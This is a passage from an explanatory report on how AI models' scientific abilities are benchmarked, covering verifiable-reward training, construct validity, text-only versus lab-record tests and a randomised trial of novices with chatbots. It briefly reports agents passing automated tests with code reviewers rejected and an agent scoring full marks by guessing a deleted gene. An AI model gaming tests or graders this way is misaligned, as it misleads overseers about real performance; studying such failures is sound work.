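4. It adjusts the model's internal weights so that the steps in the accepted proofs become more likely and those in the rejected ones less likely.
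5. The cycle repeats with other theorems.

A developer can run this loop millions of times because nobody has to write a reference proof or mark an attempt. The same loop works for computer code with automatic tests. It does not work for a question such as "Is this theorem worth proving?", because no program can score the answer as 1 or 0. AI skill should therefore grow fastest on problems whose answers a program can check.

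The method has a limit that matters for open problems. If all eight attempts at a theorem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that theorem. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the model proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in eight is only 0.8%. The poor results on the Erdős problems are therefore consistent with the explanation, which predicts skill on problems within reach of those used in training, not on every problem whose solution a program can check.

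Outsiders cannot easily establish whether this is why models are good at mathematics. *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a news feature in the Czech business newspaper e15, describes verified proofs as ideal training data for the next generation of models but does not test the claim. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making models behave as intended), without separating their effects.

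### Tests of the explanation

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with human review of the same code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source software projects. It passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but reviewers judged none of the passing solutions they inspected ready to merge into the project. Common faults were missing documentation, too few tests written by the agent and poor code quality. The model is long out of date, so these percentages don't describe current models.

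Training that rewarded only passing tests could explain this result, but the agent may also not have known the maintainers' unwritten standards. METR didn't compare models trained with and without verifiable rewards, so its result shows that a test and a reviewer can measure different things but doesn't establish the cause.

A more direct test is to train a model on work that no program can check. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. They extracted research goals and grading rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the model graded the plans. Human experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the machine learning goals they judged. Developers can therefore improve a model at some open-ended work, at least, without an answer key. However, the experts judged only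 the plans, which could read well and still fail when carried out.

Three other explanations could produce the same pattern of strong mathematics and weak open-ended research.

Open-ended projects are usually longer than well-defined problems, and errors accumulate with length. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. If length explains the lower scores on open-ended projects, scores should recover when researchers split a long project into short parts without changing anything else. Length alone does not stop every system, since OpenAI's model reportedly worked for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, with another 17 for formalisation and checking. Length may lower scores mainly where no checker catches errors along the way, in which case length and checkability are parts of the same explanation.

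Missing context is another possible explanation. A mathematical statement contains nearly everything the solver needs, while a research project depends on conversations, failed attempts and local standards that nobody has written down. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a laboratory's notes and asking the same reviewers to judge its work again. If their judgments hardly changed, missing context would not be the main problem.

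Models may also have been trained on too little text from the relevant field. If so, more training on such text, without rewards, should close the gap. The small model that matched Astra on materials science questions after further training is some evidence for this.

An experiment could separate these explanations from the effect of verifiable rewards. Researchers would train copies of one model on tasks of the same length and subject, with the same background material. One copy would be rewarded based on a program's check of its answers and another based on experts' marks. Reviewers would then judge both copies' work on new open-ended tasks without knowing which copy produced it. If the copy trained on experts' marks did much better, that would suggest that the choice of reward itself matters.

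### Choosing the problem

Every test in this section begins after someone has picked the question. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their own benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results in a proof) is often much harder than proving them. Bloom used open-ended judgment to select the 68 problems. He calls the selection very personal and subjective, and expects that other mathematicians would have made different lists.

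The October manuscripts may contain some evidence on whether a model can do this part of the work. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's query about this. If the mathematicians are right, judging the model's taste would require experts to rate every question it considered, without knowing which ones it had solved.

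## What a text-only test of science leaves out

A mathematician can do a whole project in writing, so a written test can set the real task. Much of biology and chemistry also depends on images, samples and instruments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FrontierScience leaves these out.

The Olympiad and Research questions are both text-only, so that limitation can't explain why models scored much lower on the Research set. The gap is therefore not evidence of how well models would do in a laboratory.

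### What a score is evidence of

Test designers call this a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a test score can mislead. The test may be too narrow, like a written exam used to measure how well people drive. Or the score may depend on something irrelevant to the skill being tested. A science exam written in difficult prose gives weak readers scores that are too low, while clues in the wording can make scores too high.

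*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* gives a clear example of an inflated score. The researchers deleted the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, from a dataset and then asked an agent which gene identifies those cells. The agent found that the gene PECAM1 was missing but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks.

Messick treats validity as a property of how people interpret a test's scores, not of the test itself. The lack of a wet lab therefore does not make FrontierScience defective, provided that people read its scores as a measure of written problem-solving. It becomes a problem when someone uses the scores to predict how well a model would run experiments.

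Developers often don't check such predictions. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. The review is too old to cover recent agent tests such as GeneBench-Pro.

### A gel described in words

A sample biology question from FrontierScience shows what a text-only test leaves out. In the question, researchers treat human cells with camptothecin, a drug that slows the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. They measure the RNA of one gene with a gel, a slab in which an electric current sorts molecules by length. The gel has a band at 2,000 bases, although the gene's sequence suggests 2,300. When they repeat the experiment, also adding trichostatin A, a drug that loosens the packing of DNA, the gel has a strong band at 2,300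 and a faint one at 2,000.

The solver has to say what mainly controls how the cell cuts and joins this RNA. The answer is the speed of the copying enzyme, because the first drug slows it and the second speeds it up.

The question tests reasoning well, but by the time the solver reads it, other people have done four parts of the work:

- *Perception.* Someone looked at the gel and decided where the bands were and which was faint.
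- *Physical skill.* Someone grew the cells, extracted the RNA without destroying it and ran the gel properly.
- *The choice of the next experiment.* Someone picked trichostatin A out of many possible drugs.
- *Learning from a surprise.* Someone noticed that 300 bases were missing. The question puts the expected length right next to the measured one, so the solver can hardly overlook the difference.

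Only the first two omissions follow from the lack of images and physical samples. A tester could measure the other two entirely in text, with a simulated laboratory that lets the model choose experiments and returns written results. FrontierScience leaves them out because it allows only one reply to each question. The claim about text-only tests therefore combines two complaints, one about the text format and one about the single reply.

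### Eyes, hands and tacit knowledge

Real gels are often harder to read than the question suggests. Bands smear, and a faint one may be contamination. By calling a band "faint", the question's writer has already decided that it is real.

A text-only test also leaves out the difficulties of handling equipment and materials. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that instruments drift out of calibration and that materials spill, wear and react. Two machines of the same type may need different movements to carry out the same instruction. A chemist also can't return a sample to its state the day before, as a programmer can with a file.

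Scientists learn many practical skills that they never write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new type of gas laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that none of the scientists he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one.

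Collins later studied a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals that took Western groups about 20 years to repeat. The technique included greasing the thread that held the crystal, and one Russian experimenter used grease from his own skin. A visitor could learn this by watching, but few authors would think to put it in a paper.

Language models learn mostly from text, so they probably lack some of the knowledge that a laboratory can't get from papers alone. Their gaps may be smaller than the laboratory's, since a trick that one group never published may appear in another's manual. Collins distinguishes knowledge that people could write down but haven't from knowledge that depends on having a body. A model could acquire the first kind from better documents. It would need a technician or a robot for the second, but with that help its lack of hands might matter little.

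A written test is poorly suited to measuring either kind. The people who write it can ask only about tricks they know they use.

### A reaction that failed for one of four reasons

A small calculation shows how much the choice of experiments can matter. Suppose a reaction has produced nothing and there are four equally likely causes: a dead catalyst, wet solvent, degraded starting material or too low a temperature. Even a perfect chemist who has to name the cause from a written description of the failure will be right only 25% of the time.

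In a laboratory, the chemist can use the result of one test to choose the next. The chemist can first run the reaction again with a fresh catalyst and dry solvent. If it works, one of those two was at fault, and the chemist next replaces only the catalyst. If it fails, the cause is the starting material or the temperature, and the chemist next raises only the temperature.

Each test halves the possibilities. If both are 90% reliable and their errors are independent, the chemist has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of identifying the cause.

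A badly chosen test helps much less. If the chemist repeats the reaction without changing anything, it will fail again whatever the cause, and the chance of identifying the cause stays at 25%. Running the first good test twice raises the chance to only 45%, because the chemist still has to guess between the two remaining causes.

Three imaginary solvers show what different kinds of test would measure:

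| Solver | Written question without test results | Written question with the results of both good tests | Solver runs its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses good tests and follows the results | 25% | 81% | 81% |
| Repeats the reaction unchanged, but can interpret good results | 25% | 81% | 25% |
| Chooses good tests, but keeps its first guess | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The first written question understates the first solver's performance by 56 percentage points. The second question overstates the second solver's performance by the same amount, because it supplies the results and so removes the choice this solver gets wrong. It does detect the third solver's error. Questions that supply data can therefore test how a model interprets evidence, but not whether it would have collected the right evidence.

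A written test could distinguish the first two solvers by asking which experiment to run first. This approach becomes impractical in longer investigations, where each choice depends on earlier results. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, a complete written plan for n experiments has to cover 2ⁿ − 1 choices. A plan for two experiments covers three choices, and a plan for ten covers 1,023, of which a chemist at the bench would make only ten.

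The assumption of equal odds favours experiments. If wet solvent caused 85% of such failures, a chemist who knew this could name it as the cause without running an experiment and be right 85% of the time, rather than 81%. Written tests can measure that kind of knowledge, which often makes an experiment unnecessary.

### The same problem in school science

Education researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Performance Assessment in Science*, Shavelson, Baxter and Pine (1991) asked children to find out what was inside six closed boxes by connecting them to batteries, bulbs and wires. A box might contain a wire or a bulb, for example. Both let current through, but a bulb connected outside the box glows less brightly if there is another bulb inside. The researchers scored both the children's answers and the order of their tests.

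The researchers also developed cheaper versions, including a computer simulation and written questions. In one written question, children had to say which of several circuits would reveal the contents of a box. The basic flaw of the written versions was that paper doesn't respond to what a child does. The researchers doubted that even written feedback would have the same effect as a bulb that lights up.

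The simulation did respond, but it was not a perfect substitute for the real boxes either. Some children who scored 1 or 2 with the real boxes scored 5 or 6 on the computer, and others did the reverse. Rosenquist, Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (2000), in *On the “Exchangeability” of Hands-On and Computer-Simulated Science Performance Assessments*, considered several explanations, including that the two methods measure different aspects of achievement and that some children had too little practice with computers.

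A 2009 national test in the United States, which included hands-on and interactive computer tasks, also suggests that choosing data and interpreting them are separate skills. In item results from the National Center for Education Statistics, the median share of pupils who answered correctly was 71% for items on selecting the correct conclusion, 36% for items that required strategic decisions, such as which data to collect, and 30% for items on explaining the results.

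The items differed in more than the skill they tested, and scores on the strategic ones ranged from 22% to 63%. Still, an exam with only questions about conclusions would have greatly overstated how well these pupils investigate. People also find the open part of an investigation harder, so a similar drop in a model's scores would not by itself indicate a weakness specific to AI.

### Results that contradict expectation

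A solver who chooses good tests can still fail by ignoring the results. To measure this, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* gave agents three kinds of data for 18 questions about gene activity in single cells: intact data, data lacking the evidence for the right answer, and data edited to support a different answer.

Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the intact data and 83% with no data at all. They scored only 41% when a correct answer counted only if the agent also reacted to the evidence disappearing and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed.

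When the evidence was reversed, the agents gave the new answer in 61% of runs and kept the old one in 30%. An experienced biologist might also keep the old answer, with good reason, because a dataset that contradicts a well-known fact is probably mislabelled. But in most of the runs where the agents kept it, they never mentioned a conflict. They also did only slightly better, at 67%, when the reversal was biologically unremarkable.

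The agents could evidently analyse the data. When the researchers replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the tasks, the agents followed the reversed evidence 93% of the time, up from 58%. This suggests that they had sometimes relied on prior knowledge instead of the data in the files. Knowledge that raises a model's score on a written exam could thus make it slower to accept a new result, which would be worrying in research, where the aim is to find new results.

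In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) let agents choose their own experiments in simulated laboratories. In one task, an agent had to identify the ions in a solution from a limited sample that its tests used up. The study covered more than 25,000 runs in eight fields. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

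These figures warrant some caution. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the records, including those in its own records. Agents ignored evidence most often on routine workflows, in 82% of records, even though they generally did best on those tasks, perhaps because many results in a routine workflow need no response. The rate was 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses, where ignoring a result is more likely to do harm.

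*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that an agent with a single objective will tend to discard an odd result instead of asking whether the objective was wrong. Its view of how agents behave draws on Ríos-García and colleagues, so it isn't independent support. It concedes that people don't naturally ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, and that scientists learn to through years of training.

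### What written tests do well

Written tests are still useful for what they can measure, and they are practical to repeat on a large scale. Each model wrote 3,800 answers for FrontierScience's published scores, including 1,800 to Research questions. A person who spent three hours on each Research answer, the low end of the intended time, would need 5,400 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Experiments would also require paying for materials and waiting for cells to grow.

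The large number of answers also makes scores more precise. If a laboratory test had only ten tasks and a model passed half of them, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points. Shavelson and colleagues found that hands-on tests were expensive and delicate. They also found that children who did well on one investigation often did badly on another, so one impressive experiment is weak evidence of general laboratory skill.

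Results from written tests are also easier to compare, because every model gets the same question, whereas with real samples one model might get a bad batch. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that most benchmarks are public, so others can reproduce and verify the results, as Vals AI did for GPQA.

Text-only tests are also safe, since a wrong written answer about a toxic gas hurts nobody. Simulations share this advantage and let testers repeat rare accidents, though Zhu and Cai warn against forgetting which uncertainties the simulation has removed.

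In some fields, leaving out laboratory work barely limits a text-only test. A theorist can derive the frequencies of plasma waves without a lab. A geneticist analysing existing data doesn't need one either, but does need judgment about how others collected the data. In these fields, a test with one reply per question still leaves out the choice of what to do next.

Early evidence is mixed on whether written scores predict laboratory performance. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents on work with an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a very fine tip. Claude 3.5 Sonnet excelled at written questions about materials but did unexpectedly badly at the microscope work.

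Ríos-García and colleagues, however, found written questions informative. They gave their three models diagnostic questions on each field and used the answers to estimate how well each model could reason about it. These estimates accounted for 41% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, compared with 1.5% for the choice between two harnesses. But three models are very few for such an analysis, and because the experiments were simulated, the study can't show whether written questions also predict how well a model handles real samples.

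## Tests built from laboratory images and experiment records

Laboratories keep gel photographs, instrument files and notes on what they decided to do next. A tester can give a model these records without running a new experiment. Such tests include perception and part of the choice of the next experiment, two of the four things that a written question leaves out. The model still handles no samples and never sees the result of an experiment it chose.

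### Gels, plates and a wrong colony

OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026, with 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that everyday experiments fail, produce ambiguous images and contradict each other. Benchmarks built from figures in scientific papers may miss these problems, because authors choose their clearest figures.

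According to a DeepTech深科技 news report, *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo based the tasks on real experiments. The agent has to interpret gel images, images of bacterial colony plates, microscope images or instrument readings, spot errors, and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra earned an average of 66.7% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, but these scores don't show how a trained technician would do.

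One of the tasks involves colony PCR, a standard check after a biologist has tried to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria. Only some of the colonies on the plate will carry the piece correctly. To find them, the biologist copies the stretch of DNA where the piece should be and measures the length of the copies on a gel. For example, if the stretch is 300 bases long without the piece and the piece adds 900, a band at 1,200 rather than 300 shows that the colony has the piece.

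Astra identified the gel's two band patterns but matched them to the wrong experimental identities and picked the wrong colony. The mistake was in interpreting the bands, so a text-only question that listed their lengths could have caught it too. A low score on an image-based test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't read images.

In another task, Astra counted colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% above the reference count. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the total. On a plate with 100 colonies, an agent that missed five and counted 17 empty spots would report 112.

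How much this matters depends on the purpose of the count. A biologist who wants to know how many bacteria a sample held can often accept a 12% error, since a count of about 100 varies by roughly 10 from plate to plate by chance. Someone who wants to pick colonies and grow them needs to know where each colony is.

DeepTech深科技 reports that OpenAI warns the higher score doesn't make the model's judgments reliable. OpenAI says the model could still improve at reading images, applying the experiment's context and checking controls, which are samples whose result the biologist knows in advance. If a control looks wrong, the biologist may be unable to interpret the rest of the gel.

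### Finding the figure before reading it

In a real project, the model may also have to find the evidence. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, measures how much this adds to the difficulty. Its questions about scientific figures come in three versions. The model gets an image of the figure in the first, gets the whole paper in the second, and has to find the paper itself in the third.

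Accuracy fell from the first version to the second and again to the third. Much of the loss came from difficulty finding the evidence, since the models read the figures well when they were given the image. Questions about tables showed the same pattern. This comparison is cleaner than the one between FrontierScience's two sets because the figures stay the same and only how the model gets to them changes.

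The models also did very poorly when they had to retrieve a DNA sequence from a database. They did much better when the sequence was in the prompt or in an attached file.

LABBench2 succeeds LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 questions that Rodriques (2024) announced in *LAB-Bench* for the research organisation FutureHouse. Neither is related to Gamow Labs' LabBench, described below. On the kinds of task that both versions cover, accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2, depending on the model and the task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic questions.

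That is plausible, but several things changed at once. The new benchmark requires open answers instead of multiple choice. With four options, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest will score 70%. Without the options, it would score 60% on the same questions. The new questions also require models to work with files, databases and long documents. The models in the comparison included GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the scores are also out of date.

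Another part of LABBench2 tests troubleshooting. Experts take a laboratory protocol and introduce an error that would clearly ruin the experiment, such as a changed incubation temperature. They describe the bad result, and the model has to name the one error that explains it. The experts know the answer because they introduced the error. When an experiment fails in a real laboratory, there may be more than one cause, and the fault may lie outside the protocol, such as in a contaminated bottle.

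Benchling, which makes software for laboratory records, has built a troubleshooting test from thousands of real experiments. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, its president, Singhal, argues that a textbook can explain gene editing but can't teach anyone what to do when the cells die.

### Twenty decisions from laboratory archives

Gamow Labs, a company that works on AI and biological experiments, tried to measure how well AI agents choose the next step in research. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) searched real drug discovery and genomics records for points at which a laboratory had made a decision. Each of the 20 tasks gives the agent the records that existed at that point, but not the laboratory's interpretation or decision. The agent has to commit to a next step without being told which records matter.

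Each task has 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria based on what the laboratory decided. Biologists checked every task, and the team reworked tasks that a model solved too easily. Five agents attempted each task once, each using its own developer's harness.

| Agent | All criteria (95% interval) | Core decisions | Integrating evidence | Experiment design | Median minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
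| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% (34–48) | 52% | 47% | 3% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% (33–49) | 43% | 53% | 9% | 35 |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% (23–37) | 30% | 22% | 0% | 14 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% (23–34) | 26% | 36% | 3% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% (13–24) | 17% | 11% | 3% | 13 |

The agents did worst on criteria that required choosing, committing or ranking. Across all five agents, they met 21% of these, compared with 47% of the criteria that required identifying what something is, such as what a measurement represents. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

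This is better evidence for the first claim than a comparison between two benchmarks, because the records, agents and set-up are the same for both kinds of criteria. But the answer key for what a measurement represents contains facts, while the key for which experiment should come first contains one laboratory's judgment. Some of the gap could therefore come from agents making good choices that differed from the laboratory's.

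Reilly and colleagues write that agents "excel at interpreting previous experiments". That is too generous, because the agents failed more than half the time even on the type of criterion they handled best. Astra would have met only about 49% of the criteria even if the 70 on experiment design were excluded.

The sample is also small, since the 406 criteria come from 20 tasks. Reilly and colleagues sort the tasks into analysis, review and design, with 261, 84 and 61 criteria. At 20 to 22 criteria per task, that makes 13 analysis tasks, four review tasks and three design tasks. Some criteria on experiment design must appear in the other tasks, since there are 70 of them and the design tasks have only 61 criteria. Still, three design tasks are very few for a general conclusion about whether agents can design experiments, and with one run per task, nobody can tell whether a failure is consistent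 or due to chance.

The agents tended to fail the same criteria. All five failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria. If their failures had been independent, that number would have been about 59. Either current models share a weakness, or many of the criteria are nearly impossible to meet from the records.

### One added sentence

Reilly and colleagues ran a small experiment to rule out the second explanation. They chose five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and gave Astra those tasks again, with one extra sentence that pointed to evidence it already had but did not state the answer. Astra then made the laboratory's decision in all five.

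In one task, a compound kills cells and triggers NF-κB, a signalling system that switches on many genes when a cell is under stress, more strongly than three other treatments that kill cells. No experiment in the records tests whether this signalling causes the deaths or just accompanies them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. With the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" added, Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

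Another task concerns Tn5, an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments for sequencing. The laboratory had tried different amounts of the enzyme for different times. With 5 microlitres for two minutes, most fragments were around 210 bases long and few were much longer. With 2.5 microlitres for five minutes, the peak was at 238 bases, but many fragments were far longer, some over 1,000 bases, because the enzyme had left DNA uncut. All five agents chose the second condition for its larger peak. Given the extra sentence, an instruction to judge each trace by its whole size distribution, Astra chose the first condition, as the laboratory had.

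Luck is a poor explanation for five successes out of five. Even if Astra had a 30% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without help, it would get all five right only about one time in 400.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. The experiment supports part of this, since Astra knew enough biology to act on the sentence and the five decisions were not impossible. The experiment is also close to the comparison that GeneBench-Pro lacked, in which the same model gets the same files with different amounts of guidance.

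However, these tasks mostly tested whether the agent knew which evidence to weigh. Someone who tells it to look for the experiment that separates a cause from a bystander has done the hard part of the ranking. If the agent was like the other four, it already had the right experiment on its list and only had to move it up one place. A supervisor who gives a student this kind of advice is supplying judgment, even though the advice contains no new facts about biology.

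Astra may also just be suggestible, since the people who wrote the sentences knew the laboratory's choice. To test this, a biologist could write equally reasonable sentences that favour a different choice. If Astra switched just as readily, the original result would show that it follows advice, not that it already had the right answer.

The extra sentence helped less with the rest of the work. With it, Astra made the right decision in the Tn5 task but still met only 40% of the criteria, up from 35%. The experiment covered five decisions, so it doesn't show whether the other criteria that no agent met are reasonable.

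Gamow Labs has a commercial interest in the result. Its page on LabBench offers to produce more such tasks at scale, and a company that sells this kind of data benefits if the best models fail and a little guidance seems to fix the problem. The scores may still be accurate, but outsiders would need the company's cooperation to check them because the tasks are private.

### Reading molecules and choosing among them

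OpenAI's MedChemBench, released on 20 November 2026, tests reasoning in medicinal chemistry, the work of turning a molecule with a useful effect into a possible drug. Its 99 problems draw on 117 papers and patents. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* explains that in most of the problems, the model gets the biological target, the goals, the compounds so far and some of the results from one point in a research programme.

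GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. OpenAI tested eleven models, all its own.

Performance varied widely between skills, which the overall scores don't show. GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules from drawings, but only about half the credit for selecting compounds and for predicting numerical values. If the overall score is the share of all available credit, selection and prediction together can make up no more than about a third of it. With a larger weight, Astra could not have reached its overall score of 83.3% even with full credit on everything else. The overall score therefore mostly measures whether a model can read a molecule and explain the evidence about it.

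These are real skills, and older models lacked some of them. One problem requires the model to assemble a molecule with an 18-atom ring. Astra did this correctly in all ten responses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all ten, and in the answer that OpenAI shows, it drew a 15-atom ring, so any reasoning that followed would have been about a different substance.

A harder problem concerns drugs that block PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers study. The model is given structures and earlier results and has to predict three properties of three related compounds: how strongly each blocks PRMT5 in cells, how easily it crosses a barrier of cells, and how fast liver enzymes break it down. In later experiments, compound 23 blocked PRMT5 at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed the barrier more easily and broke down more slowly.

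A chemist would not be expected to predict all of these numbers correctly from the drawings. Chemists make and measure compounds because prediction is unreliable, so half the credit may be a respectable result, but that's hard to judge without scores from medicinal chemists on the same problems. OpenAI states that each response was a single attempt without tools, feedback or new experiments, and that the results don't establish whether models can discover drugs or improve laboratory decisions.

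OpenAI used an internal version of MedChemBench in September, and the scores were far lower than November's. The two versions are not comparable, so the difference in scores does not measure progress over those two months.

### When the laboratory's choice is the answer key

A test built from records needs a correct answer, but the records only show what one laboratory did. That is enough for questions about measurements, such as the properties of compound 23, or about the number of colonies on a plate, if someone counts them carefully. It is a problem for questions about what to do next, because several decisions may be sensible, including ones the laboratory didn't make.

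In the Tn5 task, for example, the laboratory had a good reason to avoid the condition that left DNA uncut, but another laboratory might have accepted it and removed the long fragments later. An agent that proposed this would lose the point for the decision, and perhaps others. In the NF-κB task, Astra gained 11 points out of 20 when it changed the order of its experiments, which suggests that one decision can affect much of a rubric.

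Laboratories also choose experiments for reasons they don't record. They may pick one because the reagents are already in the freezer, or because the person who knows the other method is on leave. An agent can't infer these reasons from the records, and neither could a better scientist than the one who made the decision. Laboratories also sometimes choose poor experiments, and an answer key based on those choices will mark better proposals as wrong.

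The order of steps in a protocol raises a similar difficulty. *SGI-Bench*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has over 1,000 tasks in ten fields, including some in which the model plans a laboratory procedure. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that the models' plans had low similarity to the reference sequences. The models often left out steps, put them in the wrong order or merged branches that should have stayed separate.

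Leaving out a step can ruin an experiment, and so can merging two branches, for example by putting treated and untreated cells in the same tube. But some steps can go in any order. If a protocol begins by preparing three solutions, six orders work equally well, and only one matches the reference exactly. A similarity score can therefore penalize a plan that would have worked. The result is also old, since the models are from 2025 at the latest.

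Laurent and colleagues score the DNA assembly plans in LABBench2 with a program that simulates the steps and checks whether the right DNA comes out. Any plan that works gets credit, even if it differs from a reference plan. This is possible because the rules for cutting and joining DNA are simple enough to compute. No program can do the same for a question such as whether a signal kills cells. GeneBench-Pro avoids this problem by using invented data.

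Tests of decisions would benefit most from a human comparison. Testers could give the same records to several biologists who don't know what the laboratory did, and count how often they make the same choice. If they agreed with the laboratory 60% of the time, Astra's 52% on LabBench's core decisions would be close to expert level, but if they agreed 95% of the time, Astra would be far behind. Reilly and colleagues had biologists verify the tasks, but this doesn't show how often experts would make the same choices themselves, because a decision often looks obvious to someone who already knows it.

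Even good agreement would not prove the choice was right, since biologists with the same training may share the same habits. Someone has to run a rejected experiment to find out whether it would have been better.

### Results that a model may have seen

Published records have the opposite bias, because the answers may have been in a model's training data. OpenAI says it cannot rule this out for MedChemBench, whose problems all come from published research. The risk is lower for LabBench, which uses private records that are unlikely to be in training data.

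LabBench's scores may be too low because its key accepts only one decision, and MedChemBench's may be too high because models may have read the papers. This could explain part of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's 40.8% on LabBench and 83.3% on MedChemBench, in addition to the different tasks and rubrics. Still, Astra earned only about half the credit for predicting numerical values, so it evidently had not memorised most of the published measurements. Testers could check for exposure by comparing a model's scores on papers published before and after its training data ends.

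OpenAI has also tried a design that largely avoids both biases. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an internal test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet made public. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The experiment determines the correct answer, so the scoring doesn't depend on any laboratory's preference. Because the results were unpublished, the model is unlikely to have seen them.

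Bio-Probe's scores will be imprecise because it has only 21 results. If a model predicted 15 correctly, its score would be 71%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The academics also chose all 21 experiments, so a model could do well on Bio-Probe and still be poor at thinking of an experiment worth running.

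## A randomised trial of novices in a physical laboratory

A test built from records can't show whether a model's advice helps someone do laboratory work. To find out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best language models of the time. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

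### Eight weeks at the bench

The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. The first was accurate pipetting. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring an amount of RNA.

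Hong and colleagues told participants the goal of each task but gave them no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. As in GeneBench-Pro, the choice of method was left open and the result was easy to check, in this case with laboratory instruments.

The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

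An independent statistician assigned people to the two groups at random, using a program that drew on a public source of random numbers. If people had chosen their own group, the keenest might all have picked the models, and nobody could have separated the effect of the models from that of keenness. Any remaining differences between the groups are due to chance, which a statistical test can allow for. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the staff who assessed their samples did not, because two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together.

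A trial that measures many outcomes is more likely to produce a lucky result, so researchers name one outcome in advance as the primary endpoint. In this trial, it was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

### Four people against five

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
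| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. In the bottom row, only nine people succeeded, five without models and four with them. Two more successes in the model group would have put that group ahead.

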